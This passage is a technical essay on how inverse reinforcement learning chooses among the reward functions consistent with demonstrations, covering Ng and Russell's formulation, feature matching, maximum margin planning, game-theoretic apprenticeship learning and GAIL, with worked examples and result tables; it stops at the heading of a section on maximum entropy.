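# Choosing among the solutions of inverse reinforcement learning: feature matching, maximum entropy and maximum likelihood

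## Why demonstrations leave many reward functions possible

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL does the reverse, taking behaviour as input and producing a reward function. The agent, called the demonstrator or the expert, may be a driver, a helicopter pilot, an animal or another program.

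Much of the interest in IRL comes from the difficulty of writing rewards by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of traffic, but it must also keep a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind, and balancing these aims takes a lot of trial and error. IRL can instead infer a reward function from existing recordings of human drivers on entry ramps. A reward function may also remain useful when a slight change in the environment makes a copied policy useless, because the preferences behind the policy can still hold.

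Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Fit to the demonstrations is therefore not enough to determine which reward function to choose. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that much of the work in the field has gone into adding structure that determines the choice. A selection criterion is a rule that picks one reward function when several fit the demonstrations.

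### Decision processes, policies and features

The usual model of the demonstrator's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a distribution $d_0$ over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A cost function is a reward function with its sign reversed.

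A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, and a single demonstration is one trajectory. Discounting makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of its face value. The agent's objective is the expected discounted sum

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

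and an optimal policy is one that makes $J$ as large as possible. Two related quantities appear throughout the subject. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

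$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$ separates the agent's behavior from its rewards, because the expected total reward is $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a) R(s,a)$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total reward under every reward function that depends only on the state and action.

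In a large environment nobody can estimate a separate reward for every state, so many methods assume a linear reward, $R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$. Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features that the designer chooses, such as speed or distance to the next car, and $w$ is the unknown list of weights. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of those features:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

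It follows that $J(\pi) = w^\top \mu(\pi)$. If $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, we can estimate $\mu(\pi_E)$ without knowing $w$ by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded trajectories.

### The problem as Russell and Ng posed it

In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which objectives a given control law could have been designed to optimise, a problem that control theorists call inverse optimal control. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought the problem into machine learning. Russell's learner is given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. From these, it must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

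Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a narrower version of the problem that a computer could solve. The learner knows everything about one MDP except its reward, and observes optimal behaviour in it, either as a complete policy or as a finite set of trajectories. Much of the ambiguity arises because this version replaces the "variety of circumstances" with a single environment.

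For the case of a complete, deterministic policy, Ng and Russell found an exact description of every reward function that makes the policy optimal. They let the reward depend on the state alone, so that with $d$ states $R$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Let $P_\pi$ be the $d \times d$ matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state. The derivation takes three steps:

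1. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so $V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$. Solving for the values gives $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$.
2. A policy is optimal exactly when no switch to another action, in any state, leads to a better expected next value. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels, leaving $P_\pi V^\pi \succeq P_a V^\pi$ for every $a$. The sign $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in each state separately.
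3. Substituting the first result into the second gives the condition on the reward:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Setting $R = 0$ makes the left side zero, which satisfies the inequality for any environment and policy. The condition is also linear in $R$, so the sum of two solutions is a solution, as is any positive multiple of a solution. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at the zero reward, and some solutions that look informative are arbitrarily close to that useless one.

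In a two-state world, for example, the agent can either stay in its current state or switch to the other. The demonstrator switches out of state 1 and stays in state 2. Working through the matrices reduces the condition to $R(2) \geq R(1)$, so we can infer only that state 2 is no worse than state 1. The values (0, 1), (0, 0.001), (−5, 3) and (7, 7) for $(R(1), R(2))$ all fit.

Now suppose that the demonstrator switches in both states. The condition becomes $R(1) = R(2)$, so only a constant reward explains the behaviour. This restriction applies only to state-only rewards. If the reward may also depend on the action, a reward of 0 for each switch and −1 for each stay makes always switching the only optimal policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves more generally that, in any environment, every policy is optimal under some reward function, and every deterministic policy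 is the only optimal one under some reward function. An IRL method with a rich enough class of rewards will therefore find a reward that perfectly explains the demonstrator's behaviour, even if that behaviour had no purpose.

### Four sources of ambiguity

**Degenerate rewards.** Every policy does equally well under the zero reward. The same is true of any constant reward, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that there are other such trivial rewards. The demonstrator's policy is optimal under them, but so is every other policy, so a learner that optimises a trivial reward may do anything. More data does not help. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the zero reward is consistent with any sequence of observations, even when the experimenter can watch the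 agent in as many environments as desired.

Ng and Russell used the word "degeneracy" more widely, to mean that a large set of rewards all make the observed policy optimal. Most of these rewards are not trivial. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a walled grid that takes the shortest path to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. Only $x$ may carry a reward, or a second square $y$ may carry a smaller one, so that the agent passes through $y$ whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows it. Even the agent's full policy in that grid is consistent with both explanations. But when the experimenter in the example moves the walls so that $x$ is at least eleven steps away and $y$ at most four, the agent heads for $y$, which it would not do if only $x$ carried a reward.

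Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, does not change an optimal agent's choices. Amin and Singh prove that this holds in every environment with the same states. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives, which they compare to counting in dollars or cents. This ambiguity is harmless for an exactly optimal agent, but it makes it pointless to judge a learned reward by its numerical distance from the true one. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the value of the learned policy with the value of the demonstrator's, both measured under the true reward. This test is possible only when the experimenter knows the true reward.

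**Potential shaping.** Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state (and zero to any terminal state, where the episode ends). Potential shaping replaces a reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the reward may now depend on the next state $s'$. The agent receives a bonus for moving to a state of higher potential and pays it back on leaving. Along a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy that starts in $s_0$ loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies from that state does not move. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the idea to reinforcement learning in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, as a way for designers to add helpful hints to a reward without altering the best policy. They also proved a converse: apart from positive rescaling, any other change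 to the reward may alter the optimal policy unless one knows more about the MDP. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace related transformations to Evan Porteus in 1975 and point out that the converse rests on an assumption about the transition dynamics.

Shaping cannot change optimal behaviour in the environment where the learner observed the demonstrator, but it can in other environments if the learner stores its reward as a function of $s$ and $a$ only. Such a learner must replace $\Phi(s')$ with its average over the next states, and that average depends on the transition probabilities of the original environment. Under new transition probabilities, the added terms no longer cancel and can change which actions are optimal.

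Demonstrations only loosely constrain the reward in states the demonstrator never visits. If a good driver stays off the hard shoulder, recordings limit how high the shoulder's reward can be, but they do not show whether driving there is slightly bad or disastrous. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for an optimal demonstrator, the reward in unvisited states can take effectively any value, provided the rewards for leaving the visited region offset it so that leaving is never worthwhile. A demonstrator who takes every action with nonzero probability would eventually visit every reachable state, so with unlimited data this ambiguity would remain only for unreachable states. Real sets of demonstrations are finite and leave gaps with either kind of demonstrator.

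This ambiguity does no harm while the learner stays in states the demonstrator visited. But if the learner starts somewhere new, or if wind or its own mistake pushes it off the demonstrated path, its behaviour depends on which of the possible reward functions it chose.

According to Skalse and colleagues, this ambiguity is a problem only if two reward functions that fit the data would lead to different results in the application at hand. A learner used only to find an optimal policy for the original environment can therefore tolerate much more ambiguity than one used to understand the demonstrator or to act in a different environment.

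### Ng and Russell's tie-breakers

Having described the whole set of solutions, Ng and Russell still needed to return one of them. They added two preferences. The first is for rewards that make the demonstrator's choice stand out: in each state, take the gap between the value of the chosen action and that of the second-best action, and make the sum of the gaps as large as possible. Since doubling the reward doubles every gap, the problem has no solution without a cap $R_{\max}$ on the size of each reward. The second preference is for small rewards, by way of a penalty on the sum of their absolute values. This kind of penalty tends to push most entries to exactly zero, so that the reward singles out a few states. In the form that Amin and Singh give, the learner chooses the $R$ that maximises

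$$\sum_{s \in S} \min_{a \neq \pi(s)} \big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda \sum_{s \in S} |R(s)|,$$

subject to the inequality above and the cap. $P_\pi(s)$ and $P_a(s)$ are the rows of the two matrices for state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Every part is linear or can be rewritten as linear constraints, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the answer efficiently.

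In the two-state world with a demonstrator who moves to state 2 and stays there, the objective is $2(R(2) - R(1)) - \lambda(|R(1)| + |R(2)|)$. For any $\lambda$ below 2, the solver returns $R(1) = -R_{\max}$ and $R(2) = R_{\max}$. State 1 gets the lowest reward the cap allows, though the demonstrator showed only that it is no better than state 2. For any $\lambda$ above 2, the solver returns zero for both states, which is the degenerate solution again. The cap and the penalty weight, neither of which comes from the demonstrations, determine everything except the order of the two states.

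Ng and Russell called these preferences "natural heuristics", which is accurate because they don't follow from the assumption that a demonstrator is optimal. An optimal demonstrator's second-best action may be almost as good as the best one. If a commuter has two almost equally fast routes, for example, the true reward would score badly on the first preference. An optimal demonstrator may also care about many states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) notes that Ng and Russell allowed that other useful heuristics might exist.

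Amin and Singh tested the rule on 10 × 10 grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 random layouts of walls and a range of penalty weights, and kept the combination that did best. Even then, the estimate for the worst square was off by more than 5 on average. Measuring error on the worst square is a strict test, and a reward could fail it while still producing good behaviour in the original grid. But the rule did poorly at recovering what the agent valued from one environment.

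When demonstrations are trajectories, Ng and Russell used a linear reward and an iterative algorithm. The learner starts with a random policy and uses sampled trajectories to estimate the values of that policy and the demonstrator's. It then chooses the weights that most favour the demonstrator's policy over the policies found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the comparison set and repeats. Under a given linear reward, a policy's value depends only on its feature expectations, so each round compares the demonstrator's feature expectations with those of the policies in the set.

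### What a criterion selects, and what it assumes

Ng and Russell's rule selects a reward function, and a policy follows only when somebody solves the MDP with that reward. A criterion can also select a policy directly, using a reward only as an intermediate step that may not be worth keeping. Or it can select a probability distribution over whole trajectories, from which both a reward and a policy can follow. The difference affects what counts as success, because a criterion that selects a policy can succeed completely while the demonstrator's reward remains unknown. Other researchers compute the set of all compatible rewards, the feasible reward set, which, as *Offline Inverse RL* puts it, postpones the choice. The choice still matters once somebody has to act, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that an arbitrary pick from that set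 can perform worse than a deliberate one.

Each criterion also comes with a behaviour model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward turns into actions. Skalse and colleagues describe IRL as inverting a model of the expert's planning, and a different model gives a different inverse. Ng and Russell assumed exact optimality. A common alternative is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses better actions more often but not always:

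$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

$Q^*$ is the action value under an optimal policy, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The closely related soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus a bonus for the randomness of the agent's actions.

Changing the behaviour model changes which ambiguities remain. Under either noisy model, a demonstrator with zero reward would choose uniformly at random, so purposeful behaviour rules out the zero reward. The scale of the reward also affects behaviour, since larger rewards make mistakes rarer, but a learner that does not know $\beta$ cannot tell a strong preference from a careful demonstrator. Potential shaping remains ambiguous because it shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the formula depends only on the differences. For soft-optimal policies, *Efficient Reward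 Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the remaining freedom in closed form as one arbitrary function of state and time. Under exact optimality, by contrast, even perfect information about behaviour does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress. The extra precision of the noisy models depends on a specific claim about how people err, and is false if that claim is wrong.

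Three criteria have shaped most of the later discussion. Feature matching looks for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) built this criterion on the assumption of a linear reward. Maximum entropy, the approach of *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey), takes the most random distribution over trajectories among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. Maximum likelihood, which *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) applied to the problem, picks the reward or cost function under which a noisy demonstrator would have been most likely to produce the recorded behaviour.

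## Matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng dealt with the ambiguity of rewards by giving the learner an easier goal than finding the expert's reward. The learner has to find a policy that earns about as much as the expert's policy under that reward, which it can do without knowing what the reward is.

They assume that the true reward is linear in $k$ features, $R^*(s) = w^{*\top}\phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so every state's reward lies between −1 and 1. The learner knows the features and the transition probabilities but not the weights $w^*$. The expert tries to maximise $R^*$ but need not succeed.

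### Why a match is enough

Suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. A policy's expected total reward is $w^\top\mu(\pi)$, so for any admissible weights $w$ the learner and the expert differ by

$$\big|w^\top \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^\top \mu(\pi_E)\big| \;\le\; \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \;\le\; 1 \cdot \epsilon.$$

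The first inequality holds because the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (Cauchy–Schwarz). The second holds because a vector whose absolute entries sum to at most 1 has length at most 1.

The bound depends on the weights only through their length, so it holds for every admissible reward, including the expert's. For example, if the expert's feature expectations are (6, 3) and the learner's are (5.9, 3.1), their total rewards differ by less than 0.15 under any admissible reward. The bound also holds for a bad expert, in which case the learner does about equally badly.

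### Finding a matching policy

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm resembles the loop that Ng and Russell used for trajectories, with a limit on the length of the weight vector:

1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest margin $t$. In symbols, maximise $\min_j w^\top(\mu(\pi_E) - \mu_j)$.
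3. If $t \le \epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward $w^\top\phi(s)$, add it and its feature expectations to the collection, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the problem that a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points, here the expert's point and the collection's points. While the margin is large, the expert is ahead of every policy in the collection along some direction. The optimal policy for that direction goes at least as far along it as the expert, so adding that policy brings the collection closer to the expert's point.

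When the algorithm stops, the expert's point lies within $\epsilon$ of some weighted average of the collection's points. The learner can achieve that average by mixing policies. At the start of each trajectory, it draws one policy at random, with the weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end. Alternatively, a person can look through the collection and pick a policy that behaves acceptably.

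Suppose a cleaning robot can spend each day in the kitchen, in the hall or on its dock, and the two features are whether it cleaned the kitchen and whether it cleaned the hall. The expert cleans the kitchen on 60% of days and the hall on the rest, so its feature expectations are (0.6, 0.4). The first policy is to stay on the dock, whose feature expectations are (0, 0). The weights that best separate the expert from this policy are about (0.83, 0.55), and the optimal policy for them is always to clean the kitchen, at (1, 0). The next weights are (0, 1), and the optimal policy for them is always to clean the hall, at (0, 1). The expert's point now lies on the line between the two cleaning policies, so the margin is zero and a 60/40 mixture of them matches the expert exactly. Neither of the guessed rewards describes the expert, since the first gives the kitchen more weight than the hall and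 the second gives the kitchen no weight.

Without the mixing step, the guarantee fails in this example. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, gives a version that instead returns the single policy in the collection whose features are closest to the expert's. For the cleaning robot, that policy never cleans the hall, so it earns nothing if only the hall matters, while the expert earns 0.4.

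Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler projection method, which needs no optimiser for step 2. It keeps a running point $\bar\mu$ and uses $w = \mu(\pi_E) - \bar\mu$ as the next guess at the weights. It then finds the optimal policy for those weights and moves $\bar\mu$ along the line towards that policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point closest to $\mu(\pi_E)$.

### How many rounds and demonstrations

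Both methods stop after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The initial distance to the expert is at most $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$, and as long as the distance exceeds $\epsilon$, each round multiplies it by a factor of at most $\sqrt{k/(k + (1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)}$.

The learner must also estimate the expert's feature expectations from $m$ recorded trajectories. To come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's performance with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

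$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Neither bound depends on the number of states, a large advantage over methods that learn a separate action for each state. But the bound on demonstrations is very conservative. With 64 features, an allowed error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and 95% confidence, it requires about 100,000 trajectories.

Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer expert trajectories in practice. They tested the algorithm on grids of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. About one region in ten carried a reward, and 30% of the agent's moves failed and sent it in a random direction. With only a few expert trajectories, the learner came close to the expert's performance. A simple imitator, which copied the expert in states the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere, needed many more trajectories. Two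 other imitators learned a single rule for choosing actions in each region and never reached the expert's level, because the best action varies within a region. The test favoured feature matching because the true reward was linear in the features the learner had.

### Five ways to drive

In the second experiment, even the experimenters did not know the reward. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a three-lane highway where the car was always faster than the traffic. The 15 features indicated which lane the car was in, or whether it was off the road to the left or right, and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, the experimenters picked a policy for each style by inspection, and each policy reproduced the demonstrated style.

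The table gives six of the features for two driving styles. The "nice" driver avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, while the "middle lane" driver stays in the middle and ignores other cars.

| | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: expert | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| Nice: learned policy | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
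| Nice: weights used | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Middle lane: expert | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Middle lane: learned policy | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Middle lane: weights used | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The weights for the nice driver look sensible, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The weights for the middle-lane driver reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, but they make the right lane far worse than driving off the road, which nothing in the demonstration supports. This does no harm while the middle lane is open, but if roadworks closed that lane, a car planning with these weights might leave the road rather than use the right lane. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory makes no guarantee about the weights.

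### Maximum margin planning

Some users need the weights themselves, because they want the robot to plan on maps the expert never saw. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) addresses this case by training on several environments at once, each with its own map, start, goal and demonstrated path, and looking for one set of weights that makes every demonstrated path the best in its own environment.

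The method also demands a larger margin over worse alternatives. For environment $i$, let $L_i(\pi)$ be a loss that measures how much policy $\pi$ differs from the demonstration, such as the number of states it visits that the teacher did not. In its simplest form, the method chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_\pi \big(w^\top\mu_i(\pi) + L_i(\pi)\big) - w^\top\mu_i(\pi_E)\Big],$$

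where $\mu_i$ gives feature expectations in environment $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. A bracket is zero when the expert beats every other policy by at least that policy's loss. The zero reward does badly here: with $w = 0$, each bracket equals the loss of the worst policy.

In each round, the algorithm adds the loss to the current reward, plans an optimal path, and compares that path's feature totals with the teacher's. It then raises the weights of features that the teacher's path has more of and lowers the others. Each round needs only an ordinary planner, so the method works on maps too large for a general-purpose optimiser.

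Ratliff and colleagues tested it on route planning for outdoor robots. From a satellite image and one example path that followed a road, the planner learned to follow roads in a different part of the map. When the example path stayed under the cover of trees, the planner learned to do the same. On a second map, built from a helicopter's laser scans, the learned paths avoided buildings and grass. They also trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next move. It was right 70–85% of the time, but it produced poor paths because a good path needs many correct moves in a row. Costs that a person assigned by labelling regions of the map also did significantly worse than the learned costs.

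Ratliff and colleagues object that feature matching makes a strong assumption. A policy that matches the expert's features is near-optimal for every linear reward for which the expert is near-optimal, and they doubt that a learner can always find such a policy. The objection is weak in the expert's own environment, because the expert's policy is itself a match. It is decisive on a new map with a different goal, where there may be no path with the same feature totals and no reason to want one.

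Maximum margin planning also allows violations of the margin but penalizes them. Gammelli and colleagues consider this an advantage when the expert is suboptimal, because there may then be no reward under which the expert is best, and Abbeel and Ng's step 2 may return zero weights with zero margin. This result is a problem only for someone who wants the weights. In the cleaning example, a zero margin showed that the learner could match the expert.

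### Doing better than the expert

Abbeel and Ng's bound limits the learner in both directions. A policy that matches the expert cannot do much worse than the expert, but it can't do much better either. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the upper limit by asking the designer for one more piece of information, which is whether each feature is good or bad. Once the designer has reversed the bad ones, all the weights are non-negative, and they can be scaled to sum to 1. The learner then looks for the mixture of policies $\psi$ with the largest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights:

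$$v^* = \max_\psi \min_w \; w^\top\big(\mu(\psi) - \mu(\pi_E)\big).$$

This is a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses a mixture of policies and an opponent chooses the reward. Its value $v^*$ is never negative, because a learner who moved second could respond to any reward with an optimal policy for it, which does at least as well as the expert, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the order of play does not affect the value. When $v^*$ is positive, some mixture of policies beats the expert on every feature, and therefore under every reward that the designer's information allows.

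The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it computes an optimal policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy falls furthest short of the expert. It returns an equal mixture of all these policies. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with $k \ln k$. With 64 features and a 10% error, as before, the bound on the number of demonstrations falls from about 100,000 to about 14,000. Syed and Schapire think their tighter analysis would also apply to the older algorithm.

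A driving simulator experiment compared Abbeel and Ng's projection method with the game-theoretic method, using features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A fast expert who did not care about collisions had 1.1 per second. The projection method learned a policy with the same collision rate, while the game-theoretic method learned one that drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. A bad expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. The projection method's policy copied all of this, while the game-theoretic method's policy drove at medium speed without collisions.

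The second result depended little on the expert. When Syed and Schapire ran their method with no demonstrations, it again drove at medium speed with no collisions. The improvement came from the designer's statement that collisions are bad. Abbeel and Ng's learner copied a "nasty" driver who hit cars on purpose. Whether to copy or correct such a driver depends on what the driver wanted, which the demonstrations do not settle. When designers are unsure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. No policy can beat the expert on both, so $v^*$ is zero and the learner goes back to imitation.

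### From chosen features to whole occupancy measures

All of these methods depend on the designer's list of features. In principle the list could contain one feature for every pair of state and action, and then the feature expectations are simply the occupancy measure. Matching them leaves no freedom in the states the expert visits, because the occupancy measure determines the policy there:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

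Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that matching occupancy measures and IRL are closely related. They considered a two-stage procedure. The first stage chooses a cost function $c$ that makes the expert look cheap compared with other policies, minus a penalty $\psi(c)$ that discourages some cost functions. The second stage finds the best policy for that cost, with a bonus for causal entropy $H(\pi)$. They proved that the two stages together produce the policy that solves

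$$\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}), \qquad \text{where } \psi^*(x) = \sup_c \; x^\top c - \psi(c).$$

The cost function no longer appears. The distance between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's takes its place, and the penalty $\psi$ determines how that distance is measured. With a constant penalty, the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. If the penalty instead allows only costs that are weighted sums of the given features, with a weight vector of Euclidean length at most 1, the distance becomes $\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2$. This is Abbeel and Ng's criterion with an entropy bonus. Syed and Schapire's criterion corresponds to weights that are non-negative and sum to 1.

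Exact matching is useless in a large environment, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most state-action pairs and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore designed a penalty that produces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a smooth measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. Their algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternates between training two neural networks, a classifier and a policy. The classifier $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The policy uses $\log D(s,a)$ as its cost function, so it moves towards behaviour that the classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's.

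Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with feature matching on simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 steps each. The table also includes behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Higher scores are better.

| Task (demonstrations) | Random policy | Expert | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
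| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Ant (25) | −70 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

Feature matching equalled the expert on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with only four demonstrations. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it did far worse than a random policy, and it scored lower with 25 demonstrations than with four. This suggests that the linear costs were the problem, rather than a lack of data. GAIL did badly on Reacher, a robot arm, where it scored −67 with four demonstrations, compared with −43 for a random policy and −11 for behavioural cloning.

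GAIL also needs many steps in the environment. On Humanoid, Ho and Ermon's training used 75 million, about as many as ordinary reinforcement learning needs when given the true cost function. They set the entropy bonus to zero on every task except Reacher, so these results come from the matching rather than from rewarding randomness.

### What a match leaves open

*Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that with a limited list of features, many different policies match the expert equally well. Suppose the only feature is the distance to the car ahead, and the expert always keeps four car lengths. A driver who keeps one car length on half of all trips and seven on the other half has the same average. Abbeel and Ng's criterion does not distinguish between these two drivers, or among the many mixtures that match. Ziebart and colleagues use entropy to break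 such ties.

If the reward is linear in distance, the two drivers earn the same reward, so the choice between them makes no difference. But the reward surely isn't linear here, because the danger grows much faster than the gap shrinks, so the choice matters. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem in their simulator by using a separate feature for each car length of distance. With those features, the erratic driver no longer matches the expert. The safety of a matching policy therefore depends heavily on which features the designer chooses.

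If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of the features by at most $e$ in any state, a matching policy loses at most a further $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in total reward because of the imperfect features. This bound is reassuring when $e$ is small, but much less so when the features miss something rare and serious, because a large error in even one state makes $e$ large.

Several methods reduce the designer's work in specifying features. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extends maximum margin planning to add new features as it learns. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also builds features, but it considers the whole state space, while the boosting method compares only the example path with the current best path. GAIL goes furthest, since its classifier can use any pattern in states and actions that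 its network can represent. But with a richer class of features, the learner can copy more accidental patterns from a finite set of demonstrations.

Even with better features, the output is still not a reward function. In GAIL, if the policy matches the expert perfectly, the best possible classifier outputs one half for every state-action pair. The cost $\log D$ is then the same everywhere, which is one of the trivial solutions. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa and colleagues (2018) do not fully classify GAIL as IRL because GAIL does not recover the reward.

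Defenders of matching reply that imitation does not need a unique reward. Ho and Ermon point out that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the behaviour they produce, and ask why a learner should take the trouble to find a cost function that does not directly give it actions. I find this reply convincing for a learner that will work in the expert's environment, because the bound holds whatever the weights are.

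The reply fits less well with Abbeel and Ng's own reason for learning a reward function, which was that it is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their guarantee covers the policy in one environment, not whether the learned reward transfers to others.

Most recent work takes the feature-matching criterion as a starting point. Gammelli and colleagues present it as a practical reformulation of IRL, in which a policy with matching features is enough even if the recovered reward is wrong. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) builds on Abbeel and Ng's loop of guessing weights and solving for a policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) applies occupancy matching to settings with several interacting agents and studies how much others can exploit the imitators. Even after a perfect match, the expert's occupancy measure does not determine what to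 do in states the expert never visits, and in these settings an opponent may be able to steer the imitator into them.

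## Choosing the maximum-entropy explanation

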